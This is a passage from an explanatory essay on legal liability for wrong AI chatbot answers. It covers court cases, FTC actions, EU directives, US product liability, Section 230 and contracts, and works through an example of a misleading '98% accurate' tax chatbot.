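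The airline, represented by an employee, also offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or whether anyone had tested it, so Rivers did not have to decide how much testing counts as reasonable care. A company that could show thorough tests, a low error rate and a quick correction might win a similar case, because negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness.

Later courts have split. The Hamm court in Germany prohibited false statements by Aesthetify's chatbot without asking whether the company had been careless. According to Techdirt's *liability* page, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google in 2026 after Google's AI search summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. The Munich court considered the summaries Google's own content because they made connections that weren't in any of the linked sources. Its ruling went further than *Moffatt*,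 since the summaries weren't describing Google's own business.

A Georgia court decided the other way in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had generated a false statement for a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzling money. The court found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken this as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings, and that the host had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. An airline's customer has much more reason to believe fare information on the airline's own website.

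### Giving others the means to deceive

In the United States, a supplier can break Section 5 of the FTC Act without dealing with a consumer. The rule goes back to *Winsted Hosiery* (1922). As *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the case, a clothing maker put false wool labels on its goods and argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops it sold to knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court held it responsible anyway, since it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

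In 2024, the FTC applied this idea to Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. One of the assistant's 43 functions wrote customer reviews. According to the complaint, it added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed. For example, someone who entered only the name of a mattress might have got a review praising what it did for the writer's back. The FTC alleged that such reviews would almost certainly be false if anyone published them. Rytr settled, and the order banned it from offering any review-writing service (Federal Register (2024)).

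The vote was 3–2. The majority relied heavily on Rytr's records, in which 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. It is hard to think of an honest reason for one customer to need that many. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, who dissented, replied that the complaint didn't identify any published reviews. They also thought people could use the function to draft honest reviews. Ferguson warned that under the majority's theory, makers of pencils and printers would also be breaking the law, because people can use those products to deceive.

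The FTC, by then under Ferguson's leadership, set the order aside on 22 December 2025, with Rytr's consent (Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025)). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the White House's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review orders that burden AI innovation. It also lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable:

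- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break Section 5.

The FTC concluded that Rytr fitted none of them, which is convincing for the first two. The third is harder to rule out, because a company that sees one account produce 10,000 reviews has some reason for suspicion, even without proof that anybody posted them. The two sides also agreed on the principle more than the vote suggests. Lekas, writing for a software industry association, quotes Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, as wanting to reach developers who "knew or should have known" that scammers would use a tool designed for deepfakes of tax officials. Ferguson would presumably agree about a tool designed for that purpose.

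The withdrawal matters little for capability claims, which belong to the first situation. If Firm A gave Firm B a sales sheet with an invented accuracy figure for tax questions, and Firm B passed it on to consumers, the FTC could pursue both. The case is harder if Firm A honestly wrote "98% on simple test questions" and Firm B dropped the last four words. Firm A would then be safe unless it knew about the omission. In *Waltham Watch*, which Ferguson cites, a clockmaker had licensed its famous name to a company that used it to mislead buyers. A court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing.

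### Compensation in the European Union

A fine paid to the state doesn't compensate the customer. The EU's newest rules on compensation are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

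The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The manufacturer is liable, and so is a company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product. If a defective component caused the harm, its maker is liable too, so an injured person could sue Firm A, Firm B and a bank that sold the chatbot as its own. She can claim the whole amount from any liable company, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. None of these companies can use a contract to exclude its liability to her.

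A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider its presentation and instructions, so advertising can help make a product defective. Suppose two companies sell the same chatbot, which misses a dangerous combination of two medicines. One presents it as a writing assistant, and the other as a tool that "checks your prescriptions". People are entitled to expect far more safety from the second company's product.

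Instructions that tell people how to use a product safely can help the company, but only up to a point. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A line under the prescription checker warning that it may make mistakes would therefore be a poor defence.

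The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a tax penalty, so the tax chatbot's customer would have no claim under it if the chatbot cost her €600. It also leaves out discrimination and breaches of privacy. It does cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data that she doesn't use for work, so she might have a claim if the chatbot had deleted her family photographs.

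Even a user who is physically hurt by bad advice may have trouble claiming, because the new directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the older directive, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that its chatbot's answers are information too. The claimant could reply that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas the software produced it, and that under the preamble manufacturers are liable for harmful behaviour by products designed to develop unexpected behaviour. The claimant seems to have the better argument, but no court has decided the question under the new directive.

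A second law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, covers products that are merely disappointing. It requires apps and online services to perform as well as consumers can reasonably expect. Public statements, including advertisements by companies further up the supply chain, help set that expectation. If Firm B sold subscriptions to consumers, it could be responsible for Firm A's public claims about the model. Firm B would not be responsible for a claim if it could not reasonably have known about it, if someone had corrected the claim before the sale in a way comparable to how it was made, or if the claim could not have influenced the buyer.

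Under this directive, specific warnings also protect a seller better than general ones. A seller can offer less than consumers would normally expect only if it tells the buyer exactly which feature falls short and the buyer expressly and separately accepts this. "AI can make mistakes" surely doesn't meet that test. But the remedies are small. The buyer can have the product fixed, pay less or end the contract, so someone who pays €30 a year for a chatbot might get €30 back. Any further damages depend on national law.

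The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue careless AI companies, which could have helped people with financial losses. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those people have to rely on their own country's contract and negligence law, or on the right to remedies for unfair commercial practices.

### Compensation in the United States

American product liability comes mainly from state law. A company can be liable for failure to warn if a reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable danger. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a suit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If he argues that OpenAI should have warned him better, he will generally have to show that a better warning would have changed what he did. General warnings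 have had weak effects in experiments, which could help OpenAI on that point but could also help him argue that it should have changed the product instead.

He would first need a court to accept that the chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after eating mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, and the European court later took a similar view of the newspaper.

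*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test of which company is responsible for a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had talked at length with a chatbot on Character.AI, died by suicide (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The claims in her case and similar ones included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, according to Fortune (2026).

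In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that she rejected the argument that software can never be a product. But she accepted the claim only for defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not for the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia continue against Google, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component. A developer like Firm A might therefore be liable for a product that another company sells.

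The ruling's distinction between the app and its ideas makes it less useful to people who receive a wrong answer, because a wrong tax answer looks a lot like an expressed idea. A customer's lawyer would instead describe the defect as a flaw in the app, such as the lack of a check comparing answers with the official guidance.

The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output is speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises the judge's treatment of the question as cursory. According to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, full protection would probably defeat most such claims, including negligence. No higher court ruled on either issue before the parties settled in January 2026. The filings contained no admission of liability. The judge dismissed the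 case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

Another possible defence is Section 230 of a 1996 law, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another". This is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. The protection doesn't cover information that the company helped to create. Since a language model composes new sentences, its developer probably counts as a creator, at least when the model isn't just quoting a web page. No appeals court seems to have settled this question.

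The bank might have a better argument for Section 230 protection than the developers, because it could describe the chatbot's answers as information from Firm B. A court may not accept that argument, because the bank put the chatbot on its own website to advise its customers. Either way, Section 230 would not protect the bank's own claim of "98% accurate."

The defence has also become less valuable. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in a social media case that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge rejects the defence. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) and Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) both strongly criticise the ruling because companies may have to pay for long lawsuits that they would eventually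 win.

Congress has not resolved the uncertainty. A 2023 Senate bill to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI expired when that Congress ended. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI companies under a federal product liability law. It doesn't appear to have passed as of early December 2026, and it will expire in January unless it passes before then.

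People who lose only money usually can't rely on product liability in the United States either. They can try express warranty, which holds a seller to factual promises that were part of the bargain. A statement such as "answers 98% of tax questions correctly" would qualify, even if the seller never used the word "warranty". These rules were written for goods, though, and courts differ on whether they cover online software. The bank could sue Firm B for breach of warranty more easily than its customer could, since she bought nothing from Firm B. She might do better with negligent misrepresentation, which exists in most states in a form similar to the Canadian one.

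### How contracts move the loss

Companies in the chain usually decide in advance who will bear a loss. Under an indemnity, one firm promises to cover claims against another. A cap limits what a firm owes, often to one year's fees. Suppose the bank pays Firm B €60,000 a year, Firm B's liability is capped at that amount, and 2,000 customers each recover €600 from the bank. The bank pays out €1.2 million and gets €60,000 back, or 5%. A cap this low gives the bank good reason to test the chatbot before signing.

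Many contracts also state that the written text is the whole agreement. If the 98% figure appeared only in a brochure, the bank may be unable to rely on it as a promise, so a careful buyer would put the figure, the test and the date into the contract. Firm B may lack the bargaining power to do this, since Firm A probably offers it the same standard terms as thousands of other small customers.

These contracts bind only the companies that sign them. The bank can't rely on Firm B's agreement to bear the risk as a defense against its customer, because she never agreed to that. The terms she did accept may affect her, but under EU law unfair standard terms don't bind consumers, so clauses that put all the risk of wrong answers on them may be unenforceable. US law is more favorable to companies, because courts often enforce terms that require customers to use private arbitration and give up the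 right to sue as a group, and few people would bring a claim for $600 alone.

### What users have to check

Users are responsible for some of their own decisions, and professional users are responsible for most of theirs. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a document that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it replied that he could find them in the leading legal databases, but he had not looked there. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI, but lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate, and these two had stood by the cases after others questioned them. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings.

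A lawyer has the training and the databases to check a citation in minutes, and clients pay for that care. It would be wrong to expect the same of a bereaved airline passenger or a taxpayer. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not expect the passenger to double-check the answer to a simple question about the airline's own rules. In cases between these two, courts tend to consider how easy the check was and how much depended on it. The Product Liability Directive similarly lets a court reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but not because another company contributed to the damage.

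Under tax law, the person who files a return is responsible for it, and US courts have mostly rejected taxpayers' attempts to escape penalties by blaming their tax software. Taxpayers can avoid penalties if they reasonably relied on a competent human adviser, so someone who replaces her adviser with a chatbot may lose that protection.

### Who pays for the wrong tax answer

Suppose the customer is self-employed. The bank's website repeats the "98% accurate" claim, and the chatbot tells her she can deduct a cost that the law doesn't allow. The tax authority later demands €3,000 in unpaid tax and a €600 penalty. She owed the €3,000 anyway, so her loss is about €600, plus interest.

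Under EU law, the position is roughly this:

| Party | To the authorities | To the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Has to document its model for Firm B | Very probably owes nothing, unless it promoted the chatbot to consumers |
| Firm B | Has to build in the AI notice, and is liable for the 98% claim if it helped present it to consumers | Possibly liable for the misleading claim |
| The bank | Liable for repeating the claim, even in good faith | The most likely company to have to pay |
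| The customer | Has to pay the tax and penalty | May bear part of the loss if she was careless |

Her strongest argument is that the bank misled her about the chatbot, that she would otherwise have asked an adviser, and that the adviser would have given the right answer. The second step is the hardest to prove, particularly if she first used the chatbot because it was free. If she wins, the bank can seek compensation from Firm B, within the limits of their contract. Firm B would have little chance of recovering anything from Firm A, which never claimed that its model was good at tax.

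In the United States, the FTC would probably start with Firm B, which created the claim and had no good evidence for it. The agency has no authority over banks under the FTC Act, so banking regulators would have to apply similar rules to the bank. Firm A would be at risk only if it had supplied the false figure or known how Firm B was using its results.

The customer could sue the bank, and perhaps Firm B, under her state's consumer law or for negligent misrepresentation. The bank would point to its warnings and argue that nobody should rely on a chatbot for a tax return. She would answer that the bank put a number on its website so that people would rely on the chatbot. She is unlikely to find a lawyer for a $600 claim, and the bank's terms may require arbitration. But many arbitration clauses exempt cases in small claims courts, where she could represent herself, as Moffatt did.
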